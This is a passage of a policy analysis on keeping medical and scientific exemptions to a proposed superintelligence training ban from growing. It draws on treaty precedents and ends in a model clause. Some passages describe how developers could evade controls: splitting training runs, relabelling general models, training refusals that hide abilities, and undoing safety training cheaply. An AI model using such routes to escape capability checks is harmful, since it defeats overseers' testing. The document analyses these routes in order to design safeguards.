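**The applicant must prove the need for an exemption.** Hungary's request failed because it was incomplete. Under the American copyright rules, by contrast, renewals became almost automatic once opponents had to produce the evidence. The burden of proof may matter more than an expiry date, which does little if officials renew every exemption.

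**Outsiders judge whether an exemption is justified.** Members approved 86 percent of the methyl bromide that developed countries requested for 2005 and 80 percent for 2011, partly because the experts had recommended less. The cuts were modest, but each approved amount became the starting point for the next request. By contrast, Japan judged its own whaling programme and more than doubled its main target.

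The inhaler exemption met all five conditions by the end, so we can't tell from its history which mattered most. Comparing the two kinds of methyl bromide use is more informative, because the chemical and the treaty were the same. But expiry, proof and outside review applied together, so any of the three could have made the difference.

### The historical cases side by side

The table covers the exemptions that came into force. It leaves out the failed American cloning bills and the PFAS proposal.

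| Exemption | Direction | Substitute | Expiry | Who decides | Organised opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo research in Britain | Widened | Disputed | None | Parliament and a regulator | Anti-abortion groups |
| Toxic chemicals in industry | Steady | Often none | None | Treaty members, with inspectors | Few |
| Chemicals for police use | Narrowed for aerosols | Tear gas | None | Treaty members | 52 sponsoring countries |
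| Civil nuclear work | Text steady; suppliers stricter, except towards India | Imported fuel | None | Each member, with inspectors and suppliers | Supplier governments |
| Medical cannabis | Widened | Disputed | Usually none | Voters and legislators | Opponents of legalisation |
| Hemp | Widened; Congress is now narrowing it | Licensed cannabis in some states | None | Congress | Some senators |
| Prescription opioids | Widened, then narrowed | Other painkillers, for some patients | None | Doctors, under federal rules | Officials and insurers, later |
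| Research whaling | Widened; Japan then left the treaty | Non-lethal research | Set by each permit | The whalers' government | Australia and environmental groups |
| Small refineries | Widened, narrowed, widened again | Blending biofuel or buying credits | Yearly | EPA | Biofuel producers |
| Digital locks | Widened | Few | Three years | Librarian of Congress | Film studios and software companies |
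| CFC inhalers | Shrank to zero | CFC-free inhalers | Yearly | Treaty members, with expert advice | Sellers of the new inhalers |
| Methyl bromide, critical uses | Shrank to zero | Several imperfect ones | Yearly | Treaty members, with expert advice | Environmental groups and some members |
| Methyl bromide, quarantine and pre-shipment | Still about 8,000 tonnes a year | Good for many pre-shipment uses | None | Each country | Few |
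| Stockholm Convention register | Several exemptions closed | Varies | Usually five years | The state, then the members for extensions | Varies |

Seven of the fourteen exemptions clearly widened at some point. The rate for new exemptions could be well below 50 percent, because researchers and journalists write about exemptions that cause trouble, and hardly anyone records the ones that stay in a law for decades without causing any. Suppose that 10 of 100 exemptions become serious loopholes, and that people write about eight of those ten but only four of the other 90. A reader would then find twelve exemptions, two-thirds of them loopholes, although the true rate was 10 percent.

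Selection bias can also make exemptions look more successful than they are. The Montreal Protocol is famous because it worked, so anyone looking for exemptions that shrank will easily find the ones it contained. A failed treaty with equally careful rules might have attracted much less attention.

Even if the fourteen cases were a random sample, they would be too few to give a useful rate. For seven out of fourteen, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 23 to 77 percent. The cases also aren't fully independent, since several belong to the same treaty or country. They can disprove the claim that every exemption grows, and they suggest which rules to look at, but they can't supply the yearly erosion rate for the earlier break-even formula.

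### Would medical AI have a substitute?

The exemption for CFC inhalers was no longer justified once CFC-free inhalers gave patients the same relief. A medical AI model might also stop needing its exemption when more efficient training can produce an equally good model within the ordinary computing limit.

But a drug company may not be satisfied with an equally good model, because it wants a better one than its competitors have. Patients needed only a reliable puff of medicine. If larger models keep finding better drugs, an exemption will still give a company some advantage, however much smaller models improve.

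The best replacement for a narrow medical model may be a more capable general-purpose one, which is what the ban was meant to stop. In that case, progress would widen the exemption, as if the only improvement on a CFC inhaler had been one that released more CFCs. Developers would ask officials to approve the general model for the sake of patients, and expert reviewers might honestly agree that nothing lawful worked as well.

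AI therefore meets the first condition only where narrow models can match general ones. That seems more likely for a fixed task, such as reading a particular kind of scan, than for planning a research programme. Officials could let an exemption for fixed tasks expire without much harm to patients, but ending one for research planning might sacrifice medical progress.

How quickly an exemption shrinks also matters. American farmers kept their methyl bromide exemption for twelve years after the deadline. If a single breach of an AI ban is enough to cause a disaster, a medical exemption that shrank as slowly could allow one in its first year.

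## General-purpose AI sold as a medical or scientific tool

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already offer general-purpose models as tools for medicine and science. For now, customers mainly use these medical and scientific labels to see what a product is for, but under a ban with a medical exemption, the labels could determine whether a developer may train the model.

### The models behind the products

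When OpenAI released its general-purpose model GPT-5 in August 2025, chief executive Sam Altman called health one of ChatGPT's main uses (HLTH, *OpenAI Launches GPT-5 with Healthcare Focus as Altman Champions Medical Applications*, 2025). Five months later, it launched ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version for hospitals. OpenAI advertises "models built for healthcare workflows", which could mean separately trained models or GPT-5 with medical instructions and testing. AJMC (2026) reports that the product runs on GPT-5.2 models, the same family OpenAI was then selling to everyone. Physicians led the testing, but GDPval, one of the benchmarks named in Axios' *ChatGPT unveils new health tool for doctors* (2026), covers work in dozens of occupations, most of them outside medicine.

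Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare the same week, describing it as tools and resources that let health companies "use Claude for medical purposes". Geo News (2026) names the model as Claude Opus 4.5, which is general-purpose. *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features* (Kahn, 2026) also describes new features for a chatbot. But Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26* described "models trained specifically for healthcare and life sciences tasks". Under a ban, the product might qualify for an exemption if it fits one description but not if it fits the other.

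Anthropic had introduced a similar product for scientists in October 2025. Many customers were already using the ordinary Claude for scientific work by then, according to the company's *Claude for Life Sciences*.

Google offers both general-purpose and specialized models for science and medicine. Its AI co-scientist, which proposes hypotheses to researchers, ran on the general-purpose Gemini 2.0 when it launched in 2025. Google made MedGemma by further training its general-purpose Gemma 3 models on medical text and images. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind built with its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the structures of molecules and can't hold a conversation.

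| Product | Company | Underlying model |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Healthcare | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 |
| Claude for Healthcare | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 at launch |
| AI co-scientist | Google | Gemini 2.0 at launch |
| MedGemma | Google | Gemma 3 with further medical training |
| GPT-4b micro | OpenAI and Retro Biosciences | A small version of GPT-4o with further training, mostly on protein data |
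| AlphaFold 3 | Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs | Trained separately on molecular structures |

### When a medical label would be relabelling

Selling a general-purpose model to hospitals isn't evasion. The model may be useful there, and the company is free to sell it to anyone else. A developer would be relabelling only if it used the medical label to get permission for a training run that a ban restricted.

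Comparing a model's training cost with its expected medical revenue could help a regulator tell whether medicine was the real purpose. Suppose a developer wants to spend $500 million training a "clinical reasoning model" and expects to earn $50 million from hospitals over the model's lifetime. Hospital revenue would cover only a tenth of the training cost, so the developer probably has other customers in mind. It would also be suspicious if the developer left coding and planning out of its tests, or sold the same model to law firms under another name.

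None of this would be proof, since a charity might pay for a medical model that loses money. Ordinary text in the training data would be even weaker evidence, because a model that talks to patients has to learn ordinary language.

### A model with 0.01 percent medical training

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model with 10²⁵ operations, then fine-tunes it on medical journals and patient notes with another 10²¹. The medical training adds

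10²¹ / 10²⁵ = 0.0001

or 0.01 percent. If the model has 400 billion parameters, the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token implies about 420 million tokens of medical text, or roughly 300 million words. The original training would have covered about 4.2 trillion tokens.

Such light fine-tuning would probably preserve most of the model's general abilities. MedGemma's developers reported in 2025 that their models had kept Gemma 3's general abilities. The percentage alone doesn't prove this, because a little training can change a model's behaviour a great deal. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. A developer could also train a model to refuse every non-medical question, but the model would still have its other abilities, and someone might recover them with more fine-tuning.

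Under a purpose test, officials would look at what the model is for. The fine-tuned model would count as medical if the developer made it for hospitals and sold it only to them. The original wouldn't, even though the two are nearly the same. A year later, the developer could start selling the exempt model to law firms without further training.

Whether a model exceeds a compute limit depends on which operations officials count. The fine-tuning alone is far below any limit in the proposed bans, but including the original training brings the total to 1.0001 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above every limit. Counting only the latest stage would also let a developer avoid the limits by splitting one large run into many small ones.

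Under a capability test, officials would try the finished model on tasks such as coding, planning and AI research, and would probably find it about as good as the original. Of the three tests, only this one distinguishes the fine-tuned model from an equally large protein model. It is also the hardest to carry out, because testers have to get past any refusals and may still miss an ability, and it gives a result only after the model has been built.

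| Model | Purpose test | Compute test, counting all training | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model, 10²⁵ operations | Not medical | Restricted | General |
| The same model after medical fine-tuning | Medical | Restricted | General |
| Protein model, 10²⁵ operations | Medical | Restricted | Narrow |
| Small chatbot, 10²¹ operations | Not medical | Not restricted | General but weak |

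The European Commission already combines two of these tests. Under its July 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI Act, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A large protein model would fail the second condition.

The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. They normally become providers of a new general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used in the original training. The medical fine-tuning in the example would need more than 3,000 times as much computing to cross that threshold.

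### Research under the AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, exempts AI developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such clause, and member states added it during the negotiations. The word "sole" keeps the exemption narrow, so ChatGPT doesn't become exempt when a chemist uses it.

A second exemption covers research, testing and development on any AI system before it goes on sale or into use, except for tests in real-world conditions. This weakens a law that mainly regulates products only to a limited extent. In a superintelligence ban, the same wording would exempt training, which the ban is supposed to stop.

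The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The official text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changes other parts of the article on the Act's scope but leaves both research exemptions unchanged. Two years is a short time to judge by, though, and many of the duties that would make an exemption valuable haven't taken effect yet.

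### Medical devices in the Omnibus

The harder dispute was over products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices. A medical device that uses AI is usually high-risk under the AI Act if it needs an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that governments authorise to check products. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that most medical devices that use AI need this assessment. Their makers must comply with both the AI Act and device law.

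MedTech Europe, a trade association, wanted device law to contain all the AI requirements. With two other industry groups, COCIR and DIGITALEUROPE, it took its case to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and to member states' representatives, according to its *AI Act deal lands* (2026). The European Parliament sided with the industry in amendments that IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* dates to 26 March 2026. The Council, where national governments sit, wanted to keep both sets of rules.

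The deal of 7 May largely adopted the Council's position on medical devices. Machinery makers did better after sustained pressure from Germany and will have to follow only the machinery rules. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) claims that this will save a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year.

Device makers still got some relief. The high-risk duties will apply to them from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, and MedTech Europe lists the delay among its key recommendations. The Commission must also decide by 2 August 2027 which duties to limit where device law already protects people at least as well.

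The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI inside a larger product is high-risk. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component's safety function depends on its intended purpose "as determined by the provider". On its own, this wording would let a company avoid the high-risk category by describing its product differently. But legislators added that AI still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, however the company describes it.

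### Another attempt through device law

On the day of the deal, MedTech Europe said it would pursue the same goal through a revision of the EU's device laws. The Commission had proposed this in December 2025, while the Omnibus was still under negotiation, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. On 3 December 2026 the Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3, with six abstentions, to remove the duplicate requirements, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The full Parliament expects to vote between 14 and 17 December, before negotiating with the Council.

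Critics of exemptions would recognise this persistence, but the industry may not be asking for an exemption. Team-NB, which represents notified bodies, says the Omnibus change the industry wanted would have moved the AI requirements into device law. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that oversight would stay the same, though device makers have an interest in saying so.

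The Commission has to write the AI Act's high-risk requirements into the machinery rules, so *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes the protection as "relocated". If the new rules are weaker than the old ones, or arrive late, the move will have reduced protection.

Another part of the device-law proposal looks more like a widening of the exemption. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment now normally needs a notified body's approval. According to AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi*, the Commission wants to move some software for less serious conditions to the lowest risk class, where manufacturers declare their own compliance. Because the AI Act's high-risk category for devices depends on outside assessment, this software would apparently leave that category too. This would widen an exemption from AI rules without changing the AI Act's definition of high-risk.

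The health committee also expects some relabelling. It wants to halve the assessment fees small companies pay for children's devices, with safeguards to stop companies from presenting general-use devices as children's devices.

### Software outside American device law

In 2016 the US Congress excluded some medical software from the legal definition of a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists four criteria that software for supporting clinical decisions must meet to be excluded. It can't analyse medical images or certain signals, it has to work from medical information, and it has to support a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying mainly on the software.

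According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, software can qualify if it estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking history and standard tests, but not if it predicts an imminent event.

In 2022 the FDA read the exclusion strictly, saying that software had to offer several recommendations. The law firm Frier Levitt recounts the objection that developers had to invent alternatives even when medical guidelines pointed to a single treatment. Critics also argued that the FDA was adding conditions Congress hadn't written, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) names the current chairman of the Senate health committee among them.

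In January 2026 the FDA loosened its policy, saying it wouldn't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the agency didn't define "clinically appropriate." Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* explains that such software is still technically a device.

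If the critics read the 2016 law correctly, this change partly undoes the FDA's own mistake, but if the agency's reading was right, it is now waiving rules for products that Congress meant to regulate. The FDA made the change without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for a revision of this size.

The requirement that doctors be able to review the basis for a recommendation may still keep out some general-purpose models. A chatbot can nearly always produce a plausible explanation, but a doctor can't be sure that it reflects how the chatbot reached its answer.

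### Delay, simplification and widening

A delay keeps the same products under the rules but starts the duties later. A simplification removes repeated work and keeps the protection. Only widening an exemption removes a safeguard that would otherwise apply to a product.

| Change | Type |
|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties for medical devices start in 2028 instead of 2027 | Delay |
| The Commission limits AI duties that device law already covers | Simplification, if protection stays equal |
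| Machinery makers follow AI requirements in the machinery rules | Simplification, if the Commission copies the requirements fully and on time |
| The EU narrows the definition of "safety component" | Widening, probably a correction |
| The FDA stops enforcing device rules for some single recommendations | Widening in practice, arguably a correction |
| The EU lets makers of more medical software assess themselves | Widening, still only a proposal |

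A delay can have lasting effects. The AI Act's high-risk duties generally don't apply to systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the manufacturer later makes significant design changes. A device that goes on sale during the extra year could therefore avoid them permanently. Under a superintelligence ban, a year's delay could give a developer time to finish a training run that the ban was meant to stop.

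### Why companies would want the label more under a ban

Under current rules, companies often have a reason to avoid the medical label. Software that drafts a doctor's notes may not count as a medical device if the doctor checks every draft, although Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) describes a push towards treating more of these products as devices. In the week OpenAI launched its hospital product, it introduced ChatGPT Health for consumers, which it said wasn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. A ban with a medical exemption would reverse this incentive, and companies would emphasise medical purposes they now play down.

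AI developers would also have much more to gain from an exemption than machinery makers do. DIGITALEUROPE estimates that complying with two sets of rules costs a machinery maker €600,000, but a company that pays can still sell its product. Under a ban, a developer without an exemption couldn't lawfully train its model at all. If it expected the model to earn €1 billion, exempt status would be worth more than 1,600 times the saving DIGITALEUROPE claims.

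## Drafting rules that keep an exemption from growing

If an exemption is worth a billion euros to a developer, the developer's lawyers will look for ways to read it more broadly. Drafters can't prevent this, but they can choose rules that make most of these attempts fail. The table lists nine such rules.

| Rule | Form of creep it mainly blocks | Where governments have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of permitted uses | New categories | Stockholm Convention |
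| Exempt purpose and limited capability, both required | Relabelling | Chemical Weapons Convention, for the most dangerous chemicals |
| Quota | Large projects under a looser reading | Chemical Weapons Convention, Montreal Protocol |
| Expiry, with fresh proof of need | Any form, but only at the renewal date | Montreal Protocol, Stockholm Convention |
| Burden of proof on the applicant | Looser readings | American copyright rules, for new classes |
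| Independent technical panel | Looser readings and larger quotas | Montreal Protocol |
| Public reporting | Waivers that nobody outside notices | Stockholm Convention; American refineries, since 2018 |
| Anti-relabelling clause | Relabelling | EU rule on AI safety components |
| More votes to add a category than to remove one | New categories | Stockholm Convention, in effect |

### What the exemption covers

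The Chemical Weapons Convention has an open list of permitted purposes and a closed one. The list for poisons in general ends with "or other peaceful purposes", in the text published by India's treaty authority, NACWC. The shorter list for the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin, has no such phrase. The carve-out in Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty is open, because it also covers activities it doesn't name. Scher and colleagues use a closed list elsewhere in their agreement, which limits training runs above 10²² operations to methods on an approved "whitelist".

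Members can still vote to reopen a closed list. In 2023 the Stockholm Convention's members agreed to ban UV-328, a chemical that protects plastics from sunlight. Two years later they added an exemption for sealing tape and adhesives in aircraft. They had never reopened a ban this way, and many insisted that it must not set a precedent, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). People can also interpret the words on a list more broadly than its drafters intended. Drafters can reduce this risk by naming tasks instead of fields, since "predicting the shape of a protein" leaves much less room for argument than "medicine".

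An exemption that limits capability as well as purpose is harder to exploit by relabelling, because a new label changes only the stated purpose. Under the chemical treaty's verification rules, reproduced in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a country's main facility for the most dangerous chemicals can't use reaction vessels larger than 100 litres or equipment set up for continuous production. Even if the owner lies about the facility's purpose, it is poorly suited to making weapons in bulk.

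An AI exemption could likewise require that a medical model be unable to do much else. But Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledged that inspectors would struggle to tell benign AI from dangerous AI. Since a model's abilities are hard to predict, inspectors would have to test it during training. Both treaty drafts would let them ask for saved copies of an unfinished model and pause the run if they found something worrying.

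An anti-relabelling clause requires officials to judge a model by what it can do, whatever the developer calls it. The clause fails if the developer hides an ability from the testers. The developer's staff may be the only people who know, so the clause should come with protection for employees who report what they have seen. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement by Scher and colleagues describes confidential channels for such reports.

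### How much and for how long

A quota limits what developers can build even if they succeed in passing off a banned project as medical or scientific. The Chemical Weapons Convention's one-tonne limit on agents such as sarin applies to a country's total, so opening more sites doesn't raise it. For AI, a limit on each model matters more than a limit on the total, because small models don't add up to one large model the way batches of sarin add up to a large stock. Quotas are easy to raise, though, because changing a number looks like a technical adjustment.

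Expiry dates worked for fumigants because growers used up the gas and needed more every year. A developer needs permission only once to train a model, so an AI permit should also cover keeping and running the model. Even then, officials couldn't be certain that the developer had deleted every copy when the permit ended.

Medical exemptions can end permanently. Four countries registered under the Stockholm Convention to keep using the insecticide lindane against head lice and scabies. Nigeria withdrew, the other three registrations expired, and in May 2019 the members closed the exemption to new registrations, according to the convention's *Register of Specific Exemptions*. They had already closed exemptions for the chemical PFOS in carpets, textiles and packaging (UK government, 2024).

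The Stockholm Convention's *Revised review process for entries in the Register of Specific Exemptions* requires no specific format for a request to extend an exemption, so a weak justification may be hard to compare with a strong one. An AI treaty could require more exact evidence, such as test results showing where the best model within the ordinary limit falls short.

### Who proves it and who checks

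The two treaty drafts assign the burden of proof differently. In If Anyone Builds It, the agency's silence counts as approval, so an understaffed agency could approve runs by accident. In the version by Scher and colleagues, training can't begin until an American and a Chinese inspector at the facility have both approved it in writing. Under both drafts, the applicant supplies most of the evidence, so the burden of proof means little unless someone else can check that evidence.

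An independent panel can do that, but it may have to rely on other people's promises. Before the UV-328 ban took effect, the Stockholm Convention's expert committee received assurances that aircraft makers would be using substitutes by then. Some members learned only later that the switch had run into problems, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 1 May 2025* (2025).

Governments can also weaken a panel by leaving its seats empty. At the same 2025 meeting, the central and eastern European countries couldn't agree on their nominations, so the convention's expert committee received none from that region. A treaty could avoid such gaps by keeping panel members in office until someone replaces them.

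Under a decision published by the Ozone Secretariat, the Montreal Protocol's experts had to judge exemption requests and recommend steps to make substitutes available as soon as possible. The второй duty is worth copying for AI. A panel could identify the data that would let a smaller model do the same medical job as an exempted one.

Public reports help only if they contain the important numbers. Of the four countries that registered for lindane, only Sri Lanka gave a quantity, 137 kilograms. But full reports on AI models would reveal trade secrets and might teach others to build dangerous models. Under the agreement MIRI summarises, the details of safety tests stay secret unless the Director-General decides that releasing them would reduce the risk of extinction. A workable rule might require publication of each run's purpose and size and the panel's conclusions, but keep the code and training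 methods confidential.

### Votes to add and votes to remove

Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty would give its agency a 15-member council, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Article III*. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat but no veto, and the other ten members would serve two-year terms. Under the two-thirds rule, adding an exemption would take ten votes if every member votes, so six members could block one.

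The draft has no special rule for removing a carve-out. Decisions without a special rule need a simple majority, so eight votes would presumably be enough to remove one.

The number can't be too low. Suppose the council adds a carve-out by ten votes to five. If removal took only five votes, the losing side could cancel the decision the same afternoon. In general, with n members and a votes needed to add a carve-out, the number needed to remove it, r, should satisfy

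r > n − a

which here means at least six.

| Votes needed to remove | Members who can protect the carve-out | Supporters who must change sides after a 10–5 vote |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 15 | 1 | 10 |

Eight votes seems a reasonable threshold for removing a carve-out. One nervous government couldn't remove one alone, but an alarming test result might well persuade three. If removal took ten votes, six governments could protect a carve-out that the other nine considered dangerous.

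An expiry date also changes how many members it takes to end a carve-out. If the carve-out lapses after three years unless ten members renew it, six can end it by refusing. It would then be fairly secure during its term but much less secure at the end.

Expiry would matter even more in the agreement by Scher and colleagues, because the United States and China would each have a veto. Either country could block a new carve-out, but presumably also the removal of an old one that its own companies were using. If carve-outs expired, renewing one would require a new decision, which either country could veto.

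China and the United States would probably prefer to keep their vetoes. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* notes that states first accepted majority voting in technical unions, where the scope was limited and experts did much of the work. The two countries might therefore accept majority voting limited to medical exemptions more easily than majority voting on the whole treaty.

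The council can also get around the two-thirds rule in If Anyone Builds It by raising the general limit on training. The Director-General can propose the change, and if the council can't reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting can accept it. Ten members are a quorum, so six votes could be enough, or fewer if some abstain. Raising the limit to 10²⁵ operations would allow general-purpose models as well as medical ones, yet it would need fewer votes than a medical carve-out. Either change should require approval from two-thirds of all 15 members.

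Members can get around even a well-designed threshold by trading votes. Suppose six members want a medical carve-out, five others want one for self-driving cars, and the remaining four want neither. Each proposal fails alone. If the two groups vote for each other's proposals, both pass with 11 votes, although nine members think the first is a bad idea and ten think the second is. The political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams showed in 1973 that a series of such trades can leave every member worse off, even if each trade benefits those who make it.

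Requiring more votes might not help. The Stockholm Convention requires a three-quarters majority for a new exemption if its members can't reach consensus, according to APA Engineering's *Ethiopia Proposes Aircraft Exemption for UV-328 Under Stockholm Convention*. Under that rule, an exemption would need 12 of the 15 votes. That would stop this deal, but the two groups might offer a third carve-out to win another member.

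The deal is riskier if exemptions are easy to remove. Once both had passed, the five members who wanted self-driving cars could join the four outsiders and remove the medical exemption by nine votes to six. The six medical members could then retaliate by joining the outsiders to remove the self-driving exemption by ten votes to five. Fear of retaliation would probably keep both sides to the deal for a while, but each would have to trust the other.

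A better defence is to let the council vote only on categories that the panel has already found safe. Members could still trade votes, but not to approve something the panel had rejected. They might bargain over panel seats instead, and no treaty can stop a government from offering a loan or trade concession for a vote.

### A model clause

The following clause combines these rules, using the treaty drafts' ordinary limit of 10²⁴ operations. The other numbers are illustrative.

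1. The Agency may permit a developer to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations only for (a) predicting the structure or interactions of biological molecules, (b) diagnosing disease from a patient's records, images or test results, or (c) forecasting epidemics.
2. The developer must prove that the model serves a listed use and that no model within the ordinary limit serves it adequately. The developer must also prove that the model's ability to write software, conduct AI research and carry out long tasks stays below the levels in the Annex.
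3. No model may exceed 5 × 10²⁴ operations. This total includes every stage of training since the treaty took effect, whoever carried it out.
4. The Agency shall judge a model by what it can do. A model's name, its customers and its refusals to answer do not prove that it lacks an ability.
5. An independent panel shall test the model after each quarter of its training and before release. If the model exceeds a level in the Annex, the developer shall stop training and surrender every copy.
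6. A permit covers training, keeping and running the model. It ends after three years unless the developer proves the need again. An application fails if the Agency does not answer it.
7. The Agency shall publish each permit, the number of operations and the panel's conclusions.
8. To add a use or raise a limit or level, the Council needs ten of its fifteen votes and a finding by the panel that the change is safe. To remove a use or lower a limit or level, it needs eight votes. Existing permits then continue until they expire, unless the panel finds a danger.

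### Three applicants

The first applicant wants to use 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model that predicts protein structures. The use is on the list, the model is small enough, and it can't write software or plan anything. Proving need is harder, because the developer can't show results from a model it hasn't trained. It would have to show that smaller models fail on particular proteins and that accuracy has so far improved with size. If the panel accepts this, the developer gets its permit. The clause doesn't cover the risk that the model could help someone design a toxin, which would need a separate rule.

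The second company has fine-tuned a general-purpose model for diagnosis, using 10²¹ operations. If the original model is older than the treaty, the company needs no permit, because both drafts allow training runs of that size without one.

If the company wants to train a new general-purpose model with 4 × 10²⁴ operations first, it does need a permit. Diagnosis is on the list and the model is under the cap, but testers find that it writes software above the level in the Annex, so the Agency refuses. Teaching the model to turn down programming questions wouldn't help under the fourth paragraph. The company also couldn't rely on MIRI's naming medical diagnosis among the applications that stay lawful, because that permission is for narrow applications and this model is general-purpose.

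The third applicant promises cures from an autonomous research system that plans experiments, writes its own software and trains new biology models. Planning research isn't on the list. The developer could instead describe the work as predicting how molecules interact, which the system also does, but the system would still fail the capability test.

This applicant may have the best evidence of need, because no narrow model could do all of its work. Patients might urge the council to add research planning to the list. Even if that change got ten votes and the panel's approval, the system wouldn't qualify unless the council also raised the levels in the Annex. If such a system would be both safe and able to find cures, the clause would lead to deaths, because the developer would first have to convince the panel, which could take years.

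The developer might also avoid the clause by connecting an existing general-purpose model to several small biology models. No single training run would exceed 10²⁴ operations, so the developer wouldn't need a permit. Drafters would need another rule for systems assembled from lawful parts.

### What strict rules cost

Each restriction on an exemption may reduce the support it wins, because coalition partners want an exemption they can rely on. In 2025 the European Union supported the aircraft exemption for UV-328 on condition that it lasted no more than five years (EU Monitor). But EU officials also wanted exemptions for defence and aerospace, with longer time limits where these "highly regulated sectors" needed them, according to a Council of the EU document. Medicine is also highly regulated. A new drug often takes ten years or more to reach patients, and a company may not want to base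 that work on a model it could lose after three years.

Different rules put off different supporters. A capability test hardly affects a company that makes protein models. It would shut out developers of large general-purpose models, but most of them would probably oppose a ban anyway. Short permits and easy removal are a bigger problem for the drug company, whose support the exemption is meant to win. Drafters can therefore be stricter about what a model can do than about how long a permit lasts. This is why the model clause lets existing permits run to the end of their term, though doing so could leave a doubtful category in use for up to three more years.

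The earlier break-even formula gives a rough idea of how much support is worth giving up for stricter drafting. In its main example, the exemption raises a ban's chance of passing from 10 to 25 percent, and the ban loses 10 percent of its protection each year, so its lead over a ban without the exemption lasts about nine years. If stricter drafting cuts the yearly loss to 4 percent, the lead lasts longer than that as long as the chance of passing stays above about 14 percent. If strict rules drive away so many partners that the chance falls to 12 percent, the lead lasts only four or five years.

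Critics also object that closed lists block safe uses nobody thought of in time. For example, aircraft parts contained tiny amounts of UV-328, so countries bound by the ban on the chemical couldn't accept new aircraft without breaking the treaty. A medical list would have similar gaps, and patients would suffer from them.

Supporters of closed lists reply that members can correct a list slowly and in public. Ethiopia proposed the UV-328 exemption openly, and Switzerland answered that manufacturers already had alternatives (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Daily report for 29 April 2025*). Two campaign groups, IPEN and ACAT (2025), warned of a "dangerous precedent". A lawyer quoted in Down To Earth's *Ominous exemptions* said the change cast doubt on the convention's credibility. The members still approved the exemption, but only for a few named uses.

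The chemical weapons treaty contains an even narrower correction. Countries must normally give 30 days' notice before sending any of the most dangerous chemicals abroad, including saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories need for diagnostic tests. The treaty now waives the notice period for medical or diagnostic transfers of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, as FAS shows, though both countries must still report the transfer by the time it happens.

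Slow decisions on medical exemptions can harm patients. The Stockholm Convention's members meet every two years, and a state seeking to extend an exemption has to apply at least 12 months before the meeting. If an AI treaty used that timetable for new medical uses, a developer who missed the deadline by a day would wait almost three years for a decision. A six-month limit on decisions, with the first three months open to public comment, would be easier to defend.
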